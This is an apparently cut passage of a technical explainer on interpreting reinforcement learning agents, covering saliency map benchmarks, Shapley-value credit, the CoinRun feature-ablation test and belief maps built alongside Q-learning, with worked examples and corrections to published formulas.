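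None of the three stories was correct as people would have told it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. Their experiments are stronger evidence against the stories than against the maps themselves, since a map can show sensitivity accurately and its reader can still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Comparing maps with the network

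*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) examined the accuracy of maps from five methods, using deep Q-networks trained on four games. All five methods alter the screen and measure how the network's output changes. They are the blur method; LIME; Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a black patch across the screen; RISE, which uses random masks; and SARFA, which tries to isolate effects specific to the chosen action.

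Their first test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically. When only the output layer was random, the blur method's maps changed much less than they should have, although that layer influences the decision most. Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the formula, which adds up the changes in the scores of all actions. A patch can therefore be highlighted because it affects an action the agent was never going to take. Counting only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. Replacing the blur with a black spot made almost no difference.

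The second test starts with a screen of solid black or random noise and uncovers the pixels in order of saliency, about 1 per cent at a time. If the map is accurate, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with the advantage of the chosen action, so Huber and colleagues measured the two separately. The table gives the average area for the advantage in two of the games and omits the three versions of LIME they ran.

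| Method | Pac-Man, black | Pac-Man, noise | Frostbite, black | Frostbite, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1.23 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Blur method | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

SARFA's saliency maps score very well when tested with a black screen, but worse than a map that ranks the pixels at random when tested with a noisy one. When Huber and colleagues changed the kind of perturbation SARFA uses to make its maps, its score on noise in Pac-Man rose to 1.12, but its performance on black fell to about the level of the random map. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and found no method that worked well in every test. A map of this kind shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of altering the screen, and a different alteration can produce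 a different map.

Separating the two outputs also helps explain why most of the methods regularly marked the displayed score as important, while none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. The score is useful for judging how well the game is going, but it usually helps little in deciding whether to turn left or right.

### Blinding the network to one hazard

In 2020, researchers tested an explanation of an agent's behaviour by changing its network instead of the game. They removed a feature from the network and predicted how the agent would fail. The agent played CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. The only reward is for reaching the coin, so the critic's output is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

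They attributed the critic's estimate to the activations of a hidden layer instead of to pixels. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, the attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha \;\odot\; a.$$

This method increases the activations gradually from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way, so the attributions sum to $F(a) - F(0)$. Grouping activations whose attributions rose and fell together gave a handful of directions in the layer. One responded to saws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins.

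A label such as "saw" could easily be one more story. To test it, they took the saw direction $v$ and multiplied the weights of the following layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2},$$

which removes whatever part of a signal lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. If the label was right, the agent should start running into saws and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, the share it failed because of saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and failures due to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16 per cent. A second edit removed the direction for left-moving enemies. Failures from those enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, possibly because enemies can turn around.

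This is much stronger evidence than a bright patch, because it shows that the network uses the feature and that the feature does roughly what its label suggests. It also shows how much the attribution missed. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. With visible saws, the edited agent failed far less often, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

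The check requires access to the weights, a game that records what killed the character, and a layer in which one direction matches one kind of object. Whether a layer had such directions depended on how many levels the agent was trained on. Two of the researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features interpretable in agents trained on only 100 fixed levels, compared with 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at. Even so, many Atari games vary little from one episode to the next, so the Breakout agents may have had no clean tunnel feature to remove.

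### Separate credit for the action, the estimate and the return

Huber and colleagues' distinction between a good situation and a good action also appears in work on Shapley values. Several research groups had applied standard Shapley software to an agent's value estimates and treated the results as reasons for its behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show why this fails, using a small grid in which north is the best move on every square. The Q-value of going north is 8 on the two squares further from the goal and 9 on the two nearer ones, so the average prediction without knowing the agent's position is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the further row lowers the prediction to 8, which gives the row a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north in either row, so the row has no effect on what it does or on the reward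 it collects.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore calculate three sets of shares. In each, they hide some features of the current state and see what changes:

- For behaviour, it is the probability of the action. With features hidden, they average the policy over all the states that match the visible features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
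- For outcomes, it is the return, meaning the total discounted reward the agent actually goes on to collect. The agent acts on the visible features whenever it is in this state and on full information everywhere else.
- For predictions, it is the value estimate, averaged in the same way as the policy.

Their example is a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, the second an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. At the first junction both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. The arrow and the distance get equal shares in every case:

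| What the shares explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Return | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Value estimate | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

The first column shows why a single heatmap is ambiguous. The sign determines which way the car turns, doesn't affect how well it drives, and lowers the estimate because it reveals that the car is still far away. The sign's importance therefore depends on whether the heatmap measures its effect on the car's action, its performance, or the estimate.

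However, the equal shares are a weakness, because the method would give the distance half the credit even if the car followed only the arrows. On this route, either feature is enough to tell which junction the car has reached. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that gives no credit to a feature the policy never uses, but it has to feed the policy combinations that never occur, such as a left arrow at 10 miles, and the policy's response to those may be meaningless. They prefer the first method and warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. The shares therefore measure how informative a feature is, which can differ from how much the policy relies on it.

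The method gave sensible results in small games. In Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, the only clue to the second mine's location was one revealed number, which got the largest share for both the action and the return. The shares for the value estimate differed greatly, with opened squares counting in favour and unopened squares against. But sensible-looking results are easy to misread. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates and discussed the swapped figures. They corrected the error in 2025.

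As with classifiers, exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the shares. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, where the true values could be calculated, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also stabilized in versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, after about as many updates as in versions thousands of times smaller. Nobody can compute the true shares at that size, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown. In the small game, the estimates could also keep up with an agent that was still learning, provided the explaining networks were updated at least ten times for each update of the agent.

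### Sensitivity without a future

All these methods explain one decision at a time. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, count 105 papers that explain single actions and point out that some faults cannot be seen in a single action. Their example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10 per cent of requests, where the pattern needs explaining but no individual choice of the song does.

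Even a perfectly faithful saliency map also leaves out what the agent expects to happen after a decision. The blur formula compares two lists of action scores or two value estimates. Neither contains the states the agent expects to reach, so comparing them can't reveal those states. Shapley values for the return do take into account what happens after the action, but they combine it all into one total before dividing up the credit. Belief maps record the expected states and actions themselves.

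Before the taxi picks up its passenger, a faithful saliency map of its move north leaves the destination dark. A map of its value estimate would highlight the destination, since a longer drive to Blue lowers the total reward. But that map would not show what the taxi expects to happen at Blue, because the formula squares the change in the estimate. The destination would be just as bright for a badly trained taxi whose estimate included a penalty there as for one whose estimate included a delivery.

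## A proof about lost information, and how a belief map is built

An observer could tell those two taxis apart with a belief map. The map has one cell for a putdown at Blue with the passenger aboard, which earns the delivery reward, and another for a putdown at Blue without the passenger, which brings the penalty. Because a Q-value merges all such cells into one total, Yau and colleagues have the agent build the map during training.

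### Two routes with the same value

The proof that nobody can recover the parts afterwards uses a task with two steps and no discounting. The agent starts in the middle and goes up or down, which earns nothing, then chooses up or down again. From the upper position, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From the lower position, going up earns 1 and going down earns 2.

| Position | Q-value of going up | Q-value of going down |
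|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Upper | 2 | 1 |
| Lower | 1 | 2 |

There are two best routes, up-up and down-down, and each earns 2. (The printed proof gives the wrong starting state for the second route, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. Their theorem is that in any task with more than one optimal policy, value ambiguity makes a post-hoc interpretation impossible. They use "interpretation" to mean an account of the future states that went into a Q-value, not of the computations inside the agent.

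Two agents with identical Q-values can take opposite routes, so a model trained on the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values can't reliably predict what a new agent will do.

The theorem is stronger than the example supports. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that one counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible. Recovery is easy in some tasks with several optimal policies. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and pressing either one earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Both policies are optimal, but each button's Q-value corresponds to only one possible future.

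Ambiguity can also arise when there is only one optimal policy. A task with one available action in every state has only one policy. If that action leads to one of two rooms, each worth 2, the Q-values are the same whichever room comes next. The proof shows that different futures can produce the same value, so the value alone does not identify the future.

### What a simulator leaves out

Investigators usually have more than one number. Suppose someone has the whole Q-table, the agent's tie-breaking rule, and a simulator of the task. At the start, the Q-values are tied and the agent goes, say, up under the rule. In the simulator, this moves it to the upper position, where up has the higher Q-value, so the investigator knows exactly what the agent will do. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, the investigator knows that it will take each route half the time, and there is nothing more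 to know about its behaviour.

A simulator can also compare the agent's choice with an alternative, as in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018). A user might ask why the agent moves up and then right, and not right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the alternative into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

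$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

Here $Q_t$ is what the agent learned, and $Q_I$ is just large enough to make the user's preferred actions score highest in the states the question covers. Simulating both policies shows how their consequences differ.

How the numbers in the table came about remains hidden. A Q-value of 2 might come from experience in which an action always earned 2, or from experience in which it earned 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. The simulator shows what happens now, which need not match either kind of experience. Yau and colleagues write that Q-values and simulations can disagree because of chance events, differences between the training and test environments, systematic biases in the learning method, and training on stored experience.

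Suppose someone closes the last stretch of road to Blue after the taxi has finished training. Forward simulation shows the taxi driving up to the barrier and getting stuck. But the Q-value of its first move still includes a delivery at Blue, because that is what followed in training. The simulation correctly predicts what the taxi will do, but it doesn't show that the taxi sets off because it learned to expect a delivery.

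The same NeurIPS reviewer thought that the case for belief maps depended on such mismatches, since otherwise one could run the policy and record the states it visits. This seems right, because once the Q-values have converged, and if the environment stays the same, anyone with the table, the tie-breaking rule and a simulator can calculate the expected visits after training. The information is permanently lost only if the investigator has no access to the environment, or wants to recover expectations that were out of date or mistaken. The theorem also covers only Q-values. A deep network also has internal activations, and researchers have since tried to read plans from them.

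### Counting visits in place of reward

A belief map belongs to one state-action pair. For the pair $(s,a)$, the map $H(s,a)$ is a table with a cell for every pair $(x,u)$ in the task. Once learning is complete, the cell holds the discounted number of times the agent will take action $u$ in state $x$ if it starts by taking $a$ in $s$:

$$H(s,a)[x,u] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = x,\ a_t = u)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

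The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if the taxi is on the square below Red, the passenger is waiting at Red and the discount factor is 0.9, the map for going north has 1 in the cell for that first move and 0.9 in the cell for the pickup. The putdown at Blue comes nine steps after the first move, so its cell contains $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The delivery reward is 20, so the delivery contributes $0.9^9 \times 20$, or about 7.7 points, to the Q-value.

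Each of the taxi's 3,000 state-action pairs needs a map with 3,000 cells, which makes nine million numbers in all.

The agent fills in the maps as it learns. Whenever Q-learning corrects an entry, the method corrects the matching map in the same way, but with a visit marker where the reward would be:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

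The marker $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with 1 in the cell for $(s,a)$ and 0 everywhere else. The action $a^*$ comes from the Q-table, so the map and the Q-value are based on the same future. If $s'$ ends the episode, the future term is zero. The published formula is missing a closing bracket, which puts the subtraction inside the wrong expression.

Yau and colleagues also adapt the method to Monte Carlo learning, in which the agent waits until the episode is over and then learns from everything that happened. The update for step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$ should be

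$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \mathbf{1}_{s_k,a_k} - H(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The printed version has $\gamma^t$ where it should have $\gamma^{k-t}$, so it discounts from the start of the episode instead of from the current step. The paper's Monte Carlo formula for Q-values has the correct exponent. The error makes no difference when the discount factor is 1, as in the blackjack and cartpole experiments.

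A third version covers double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables to reduce overestimation. This version keeps a set of belief maps for each Q-table and updates each set along with its table.

### A corridor with two steps

In a small example, a corridor has two squares, A and B, followed by an exit. The only action is to move forward, so each square can stand for a state-action pair. Leaving A earns nothing and leaving B earns 10. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all tables start at zero. The agent updates each square's entries as it leaves that square.

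On the first pass, the agent leaves A and finds no reward and no value at B, so $Q(A)$ stays at 0. Its map gets half a visit to A. The agent then leaves B and receives 10, which raises $Q(B)$ to 5 and puts half a visit to B in the map for B. On the second pass, the updates for A are:

$$Q(A) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0) = 2.25$$

$$H(A)[A] = 0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.75$$

$$H(A)[B] = 0 + 0.5\,(0.9 \times 0.5 - 0) = 0.225$$

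Multiplying each cell by the reward for leaving that square gives $0.75 \times 0 + 0.225 \times 10 = 2.25$, which is exactly $Q(A)$.

| | $Q(A)$ | $Q(B)$ | $H(A)$ at A | $H(A)$ at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After 2 passes | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| After 3 passes | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Converged | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

The 0.225 is low because the agent has trained so little, not because it is unlikely to reach B, which it reached on every pass. Information about B has only begun to propagate back to A, and the initial zeros still lower the estimate. Even the cell for A holds only 0.75, although the agent is certain to be there. A faint cell in a belief map can therefore mean that the agent rarely goes there or that it has not trained for long.

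Forward simulation would give visits of 1 and 0.9 from the start, since the agent can only go forward. These are correct, but they would imply a value of 9. The belief map shows why the agent's estimate after two passes is 2.25.

The learning method also affects the map. With the Monte Carlo update, the agent updates A's entry directly from the visit to B, without waiting for B's own entry to improve. After two passes, $Q(A)$ is 6.75 and the map for A holds 0.75 and 0.675. Both methods end up at 1 and 0.9, but before then they produce different maps from the same experience.

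### Why the map adds up to the Q-value

The match between 0.225 and 2.25 is no accident. Let $R$ be the table of rewards, with one entry for each state-action pair, and let $H(s,a)\cdot R$ mean multiplying every cell of the map by the matching reward and adding up the results. Yau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

$$H(s,a)\cdot R = Q(s,a)$$

for every state-action pair after every update, and not only once learning is complete.

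The proof is by induction. At the start, all the maps and Q-values are zero, so the two sides agree. Now suppose they agree before some update of the pair $(s,a)$. After the update,

$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R &= (1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R + \gamma\, H(s',a^*)\cdot R\big]\\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*)\big]\\
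&= Q_{\text{new}}(s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line multiplies the belief map update by the reward table. The second uses the assumption that the two sides agreed before the update and the fact that the marker picks out exactly one reward, $R(s,a)$. Because $a^*$ has the highest Q-value in $s'$, the result is the ordinary Q-learning update. No other entry has changed, so the two sides still agree everywhere.

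The proof for Q-learning drops the discount factor $\gamma$ halfway through, so as written it works only without discounting. The supplement's proof for double Q-learning keeps $\gamma$, and restoring it in the Q-learning proof fixes the error.

The proof needs three conditions. One is that the maps and the Q-values start at zero, or at least start in agreement. Suppose $Q(A)$ and $Q(B)$ both started at 4 in the corridor while the maps started at zero. After two passes, $Q(A)$ would be 5.05, but the map would account for only 2.25 of it. The gap of 2.8 would shrink with further training, since each update gives the starting values less weight.

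The maps must also receive the same updates as the Q-values, from the same transitions and with the same learning rate. An engineer who began recording belief maps halfway through training would start with maps that don't match the Q-values.

Finally, the state and action must determine the reward. In blackjack, sticking on 18 sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the reward table can't hold a single number for that state and action. Yau and colleagues solved this by adding separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust. The next state can be random. Although the paper defines belief maps for deterministic tasks, the proof uses whichever next state actually occurred.

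### Why agreement is a weak check

Yau and colleagues checked their implementation by confirming that the equality held numerically in each environment. A failure would have exposed a bug, but a pass is only weak evidence that the cells are right. In the corridor, leaving A earns nothing, so the cell for A could hold 0.75, 0 or 500 without affecting the total. If a task gives reward only at the goal, the equality tests only the cells that earn that reward. The rest of the map, which shows the route, could be completely wrong and the equality would still hold.

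More frequent rewards help only a little. The taxi loses a point for every action, so the equality constrains the discounted number of actions but not where the taxi takes them. Each map still has 3,000 unknown cells and only one equation. If someone swapped the later parts of the taxi's two equally good routes from Red to Blue between their maps, the totals would still match. This is value ambiguity again. When two futures give the same sum, it can't be used to verify which one a map should show.

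Ties create a further problem. If the agent passes through a state where two actions are equally good, and the update picks between them at random, the map for the previous step becomes a blend of both futures. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest pick supplies half of the blend and the one before it a quarter. A few recent picks can therefore make the map show mostly one route, although the equality still holds and the agent is equally likely to take the other route.

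Confidence in a table-based belief map therefore has to come from the update rule that built it. A stronger check would use made-up rewards, such as one point for each visit to Yellow and nothing for anything else. One would learn a second set of values from the same transitions, while still taking $a^*$ from the original Q-table. The belief map multiplied by the new rewards should equal the new values. Repeating this for every cell would verify the whole map but amount to building it twice.

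Another reviewer for NeurIPS asked how anyone could falsify people's interpretations of these maps. The reviewer suggested designing an agent whose intent is known in advance, or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. Neither the proof nor the numerical check does this.

### Belief maps from neural networks

For an agent that uses a deep Q-network, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network alongside it to produce the belief map. With $\theta_h$ for its weights, the network learns by minimising

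$$L(\theta_h) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*;\theta_h^-) - H(s,a;\theta_h)\,\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_h^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. This is the table update turned into an error to reduce. The printed formula has the current state where $s'$ should be, so the map would never learn what comes next. The matching formula for the Q-network attaches the older weights to the wrong term, and both weight updates have a plus sign where reducing an error requires a minus.

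The marker needs separate cells, so a continuous quantity such as a pole's angle must first be divided into bins or clusters. Alternatively, a network can estimate a density over continuous states.

The guarantee no longer holds for these networks. Yau and colleagues attribute this to random starting weights, which break the first step of the induction. Setting the last layer of both networks to zero would easily fix that step, but the second step also fails. An update to a table changes one entry by an exact proportion, while an update to a network changes weights that many outputs share, so correcting one map alters others. The Q-network and the map network also develop different internal features, and nothing keeps their errors consistent with each other. The induction would still work if both were weighted sums of the same fixed features and learned by plain gradient steps on squared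 error.

Small errors can also add up. If each of the 3,000 cells in a taxi map were too high by 0.001, the penalty of one point per action would lower the total by at least 3 points, which is more than twice the value of the state below Red (about 1.24).

Yau and colleagues expect a well-configured map network to reach a low error, but they acknowledge that it could still attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The equality between $H\cdot R$ and the Q-value is more useful for the network than for tables because it can fail. A large gap shows that the map doesn't account for the Q-value, though individual cells could be wrong even when the gap is small.

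### The successor representation

The idea of counting future visits is much older than belief maps. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. Dayan wanted agents to generalise better: if two states lead to similar places, what the agent learns about one should carry over to the other. For a policy $\pi$, the successor representation is a table

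$$M^\pi(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = x)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\Big],$$

and multiplying a row of it by the rewards gives the value of that state. A belief map is the same thing with actions added.

Even the version with actions came before belief maps. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used a table of discounted future state-action visits, also called $H$, to model how brains might plan. One of their algorithms updates it with the best next action, exactly as in the belief map update. Their agent calculates its Q-values from $H$ and uses them to choose actions, whereas Yau and colleagues' agent learns its Q-values separately. Yau and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and emphasise that their maps are guaranteed to match the Q-values of standard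 algorithms. The mathematics was largely in place already, and they added its use for explaining an ordinary Q-learning agent.

Research on the successor representation also shows what to expect from a belief map when the world changes. Russek and colleagues simulated two maze tasks based on classic experiments with rats. In one, the agent explored at random, then learned about a reward by being placed on it repeatedly. It could immediately find the shortest path from the start, because it only had to multiply its stored visit predictions by the new rewards. In the other, a barrier appeared on a path the agent had learned. The agent experienced the barrier only from the neighbouring square, so its table changed only there. Back at the start, it still predicted visits beyond the barrier and headed towards the blocked path.

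The taxi's belief maps would go out of date in the same way after a road closure. This is useful for debugging the taxi, because its Q-values would be out of date too, and the maps would show which visits those values still include even though the taxi no longer makes them.

A belief map also shows little about the order of events. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the successor representation replaces individual transitions with totals. With a discount factor below 1, later visits count for less, which hints at the order. With a discount factor of 1, that hint is gone, and the converged map for A in the corridor holds 1 at both squares. Random events make the order even harder to recover. Half a visit each to a key, a lever, a door and a gate could mean that the key leads to the door or that it leads to the gate. One would have to check the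 separate map for picking up the key to find out which.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* discusses how the result depends on the learning method, as it did in the corridor. Under suitable conditions, rules that chain one-step predictions together and rules that spread outcomes back over earlier steps converge to the same table, but they have different biases until then. A belief map taken before convergence therefore reflects how the agent learned as well as what it experienced.

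For large tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest counting human concepts instead of states. A chess program could then explain a move by the pinned knight it expects later. This resembles successor features, which Carvalho and colleagues describe as predictions of how much of each feature the agent will encounter. A concept map is far smaller than a map of states, but it adds up to the Q-value only if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If a pinned knight has no fixed value in points, the map can show what the agent expects to happen without accounting for the Q-value.

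### General value functions and forecasts the agent uses

An agent could count many things besides visits. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, defined general value functions, which extend Q-values to any numerical question about the future. Each question consists of a policy to follow, a quantity to add up at each step, a rule for when to stop, and a final amount to add at the end. For example, to predict how many more moves a game will last, one adds up 1 per move until the game ends, with no final amount. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, groups general value functions with the successor representation as "predictive representations".

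Each cell of a belief map is the answer to one such question. For the cell $(x,u)$, the quantity is 1 whenever the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$ and 0 otherwise, the policy is the agent's own, and the discount factor acts as a chance of stopping at each step. But the two ideas set different standards for a good answer. Sutton and colleagues call an estimate accurate to the extent that it matches what would really happen. By that standard, the 0.225 in the corridor is wrong, since the true figure is 0.9. It still correctly explains why $Q(A)$ is 2.25, because a belief map is supposed to contain the same mistakes as the Q-values it explains.

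The agent uses only its Q-values to choose actions, never the belief map. Erasing every map or filling them with random numbers would not change how the taxi drives. The map only records what went into the Q-value that decided the choice. In CoinRun, researchers removed a feature that the network used and the agent began running into saws, but no such experiment is possible with a belief map.

This also limits what "intention" can mean here. Yau and colleagues describe their maps as showing the outcome an agent is trying to achieve, and say their proofs rule out attributing the wrong intention in the tabular case. But the proofs show that the visits add up to the Q-value, and those visits can include expected outcomes that the agent isn't trying to achieve. A blackjack agent's map, for example, includes some chance of going bust.

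Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object to forecasts that an agent doesn't use. Even if a general value function shows a real difference between two actions, they argue, it can't soundly explain the agent's preference, because the agent may not have considered it. They therefore build the forecasts into the agent. A designer chooses features, such as fuel used or a safe landing. For each action, a network predicts the discounted total of every feature under the agent's own policy, and a second network combines these predictions into a Q-value:

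$$Q(s,a) = C\big(F(s,a)\big),$$

where $F(s,a)$ is the list of predictions and $C$ is the combining network. Changing a prediction can now change the action.

If $C$ is a weighted sum, the taxi could explain why it goes north rather than south to fetch its passenger. Suppose the features are the number of actions, with a weight of −1, and the number of deliveries, with a weight of 20. Going south first adds two moves to the trip.

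| Feature | North | South | Contribution to preferring north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted actions | 6.51 | 7.18 | +0.66 |
| Discounted deliveries | 0.387 | 0.314 | +1.47 |

The contributions add up to 2.13, the difference between the two Q-values. When $C$ is a neural network, Lin and colleagues obtain the weights with the gradient method from the CoinRun study, starting from the rejected action's predictions instead of zero. If there are too many features to show, they keep only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For example, if the advantages are 5, 3 and 1 and the disadvantages total 4, they keep only the advantage of 5.

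The design is circular because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. For a table-based version, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy still converges to an optimal one and that the predictions come as close to correct as desired. The result requires features expressive enough for the task and a long enough interval between updates of the tables that supply the learning targets. It is an open problem whether the result holds when those tables change at every step.

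Lin and colleagues define an explanation as sound if the weighted differences add up to the difference in Q-values. Belief maps pass this test as well, with the rewards as weights:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = R\cdot\big[H(s,a) - H(s,b)\big].$$

The formula therefore does not distinguish a forecast that drives the choice from one that only accompanies it. That difference depends on how the agent is built. An agent with embedded forecasts can only be as good as its features allow, whereas belief maps leave the agent's learning unchanged and need no hand-picked features. The features also determine how much an agent with embedded forecasts can explain. As Lin and colleagues note, a single feature equal to the reward would be enough for learning, but the forecast would then be just the Q-value.

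## Computer experiments with belief heatmaps and later outcome forecasts

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments: blackjack, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the taxi task. The discount factor was 1 throughout, so late visits count as much as early ones.

### Blackjack and a badly trained player

A blackjack player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, or "bust". Yau and colleagues simplified the game so that the cards never run out and the player can only hit (take a card) or stick (stop). A table-based Q-learning agent played 500,000 hands with a learning rate of 0.1. No situation can occur twice in one hand, so each cell of a belief map is a probability once learning is complete.

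One pair of maps shows a hand that starts at 10 with the dealer showing a 7. Both maps have a bright cell at 10 because the hand starts there. The map for hitting also covers higher totals, with a second peak at 20. Tens, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a single card brings the total to 20 with probability 4/13. Lower totals are fainter because fewer sequences of cards pass through them. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent intends to keep hitting until its total is high enough.

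Small differences in shade mean little, however. With a constant learning rate, each cell is a weighted average dominated by recent hands. If sticking wins half the time, the cell for a win keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2-0.1}\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.11,$$

however long the agent trains.

Another comparison starts from a total of 7 with the dealer showing a 5. One agent is the well-trained one, and the other learned only from a small, fixed set of past hands. The second agent's map overstates the chance of going bust after a hit, which explains why this agent sticks early. No single card can take a total of 7 past 21, so the expected busts must all come from later hits. Forward simulation deals cards at the real odds, so it shows that the agent sticks early but not the overstated risk that leads it to do so.

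### Why the cartpole map differs from a simulation

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state is four continuous numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. Yau and colleagues divided these into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges. This gives 162 situations and, with two actions, 324 cells per map. They trained a table-based agent and a deep Q-network.

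The belief maps did not match the forward simulations. Yau and colleagues think this is because the task is deterministic but chaotic. A simulation from one exact state always produces the same run, but the agent receives only the range that each number in the state falls in, and tiny differences within a range lead to different futures. If the pole tips left from half the exact states in a range and right from the other half, the belief map would show 0.5 on each side, while a simulation would show 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

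If that explanation is right, the mismatch comes from comparing an average over many starting points with a run from one of them, not from a mistaken expectation. Simulating from many exact states within the same ranges would be a fairer comparison and might remove much of the difference.

### Reading a taxi map, and the difference between two

A taxi map has 3,000 cells, but the published pictures show only the 25 squares of the grid. Yellow marks expected visits without the passenger, green marks visits with the passenger, and a stronger colour means more confidence that the taxi will go there. Early in the trip, the picture overlays several possible routes, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi drives on, these narrow to the single shortest path to the destination. A fully trained Q-learning taxi with a fixed way of breaking ties follows one route, so the early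 alternatives come from ties during training and from updates that have not yet faded, rather than from a choice the taxi has yet to make.

To compare two actions, one subtracts one map from the other. Suppose the taxi is at Red with the passenger aboard and has to reach Blue. It can go south twice and then east, or east once and then south. Subtracting the fully learned map for east from the map for south gives this picture, where a dot marks a square on neither route:

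```
  0  -1   .   .   .
 +1  -1   .   .   .
 +1   0   0   0   .
  .   .   .   0   .
  .   .   .   0   .
```

The squares marked +1 are only on the southern route, and those marked −1 are only on the eastern one. A zero means the expected visits are equal. In a real heatmap, the dots would be zeros too, so a zero could mark a square that both routes use or one that neither uses. Yau and colleagues therefore add a picture of the overlap, which shows the smaller of the two routes' expected visits in each square.

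They show such comparisons for three moments in one trip:

| Best action | Q-value | Second-best action | Q-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 7.71 | South | 7.08 | 0.64 |
| South | 11.87 | East | 7.66 | 4.21 |
| North | −2.37 | East | −5.20 | 2.83 |

Yau and colleagues describe the first pair as a real case of value ambiguity, with two distinct but equally good policies. In the last pair, going east would leave the car stuck on the same square.

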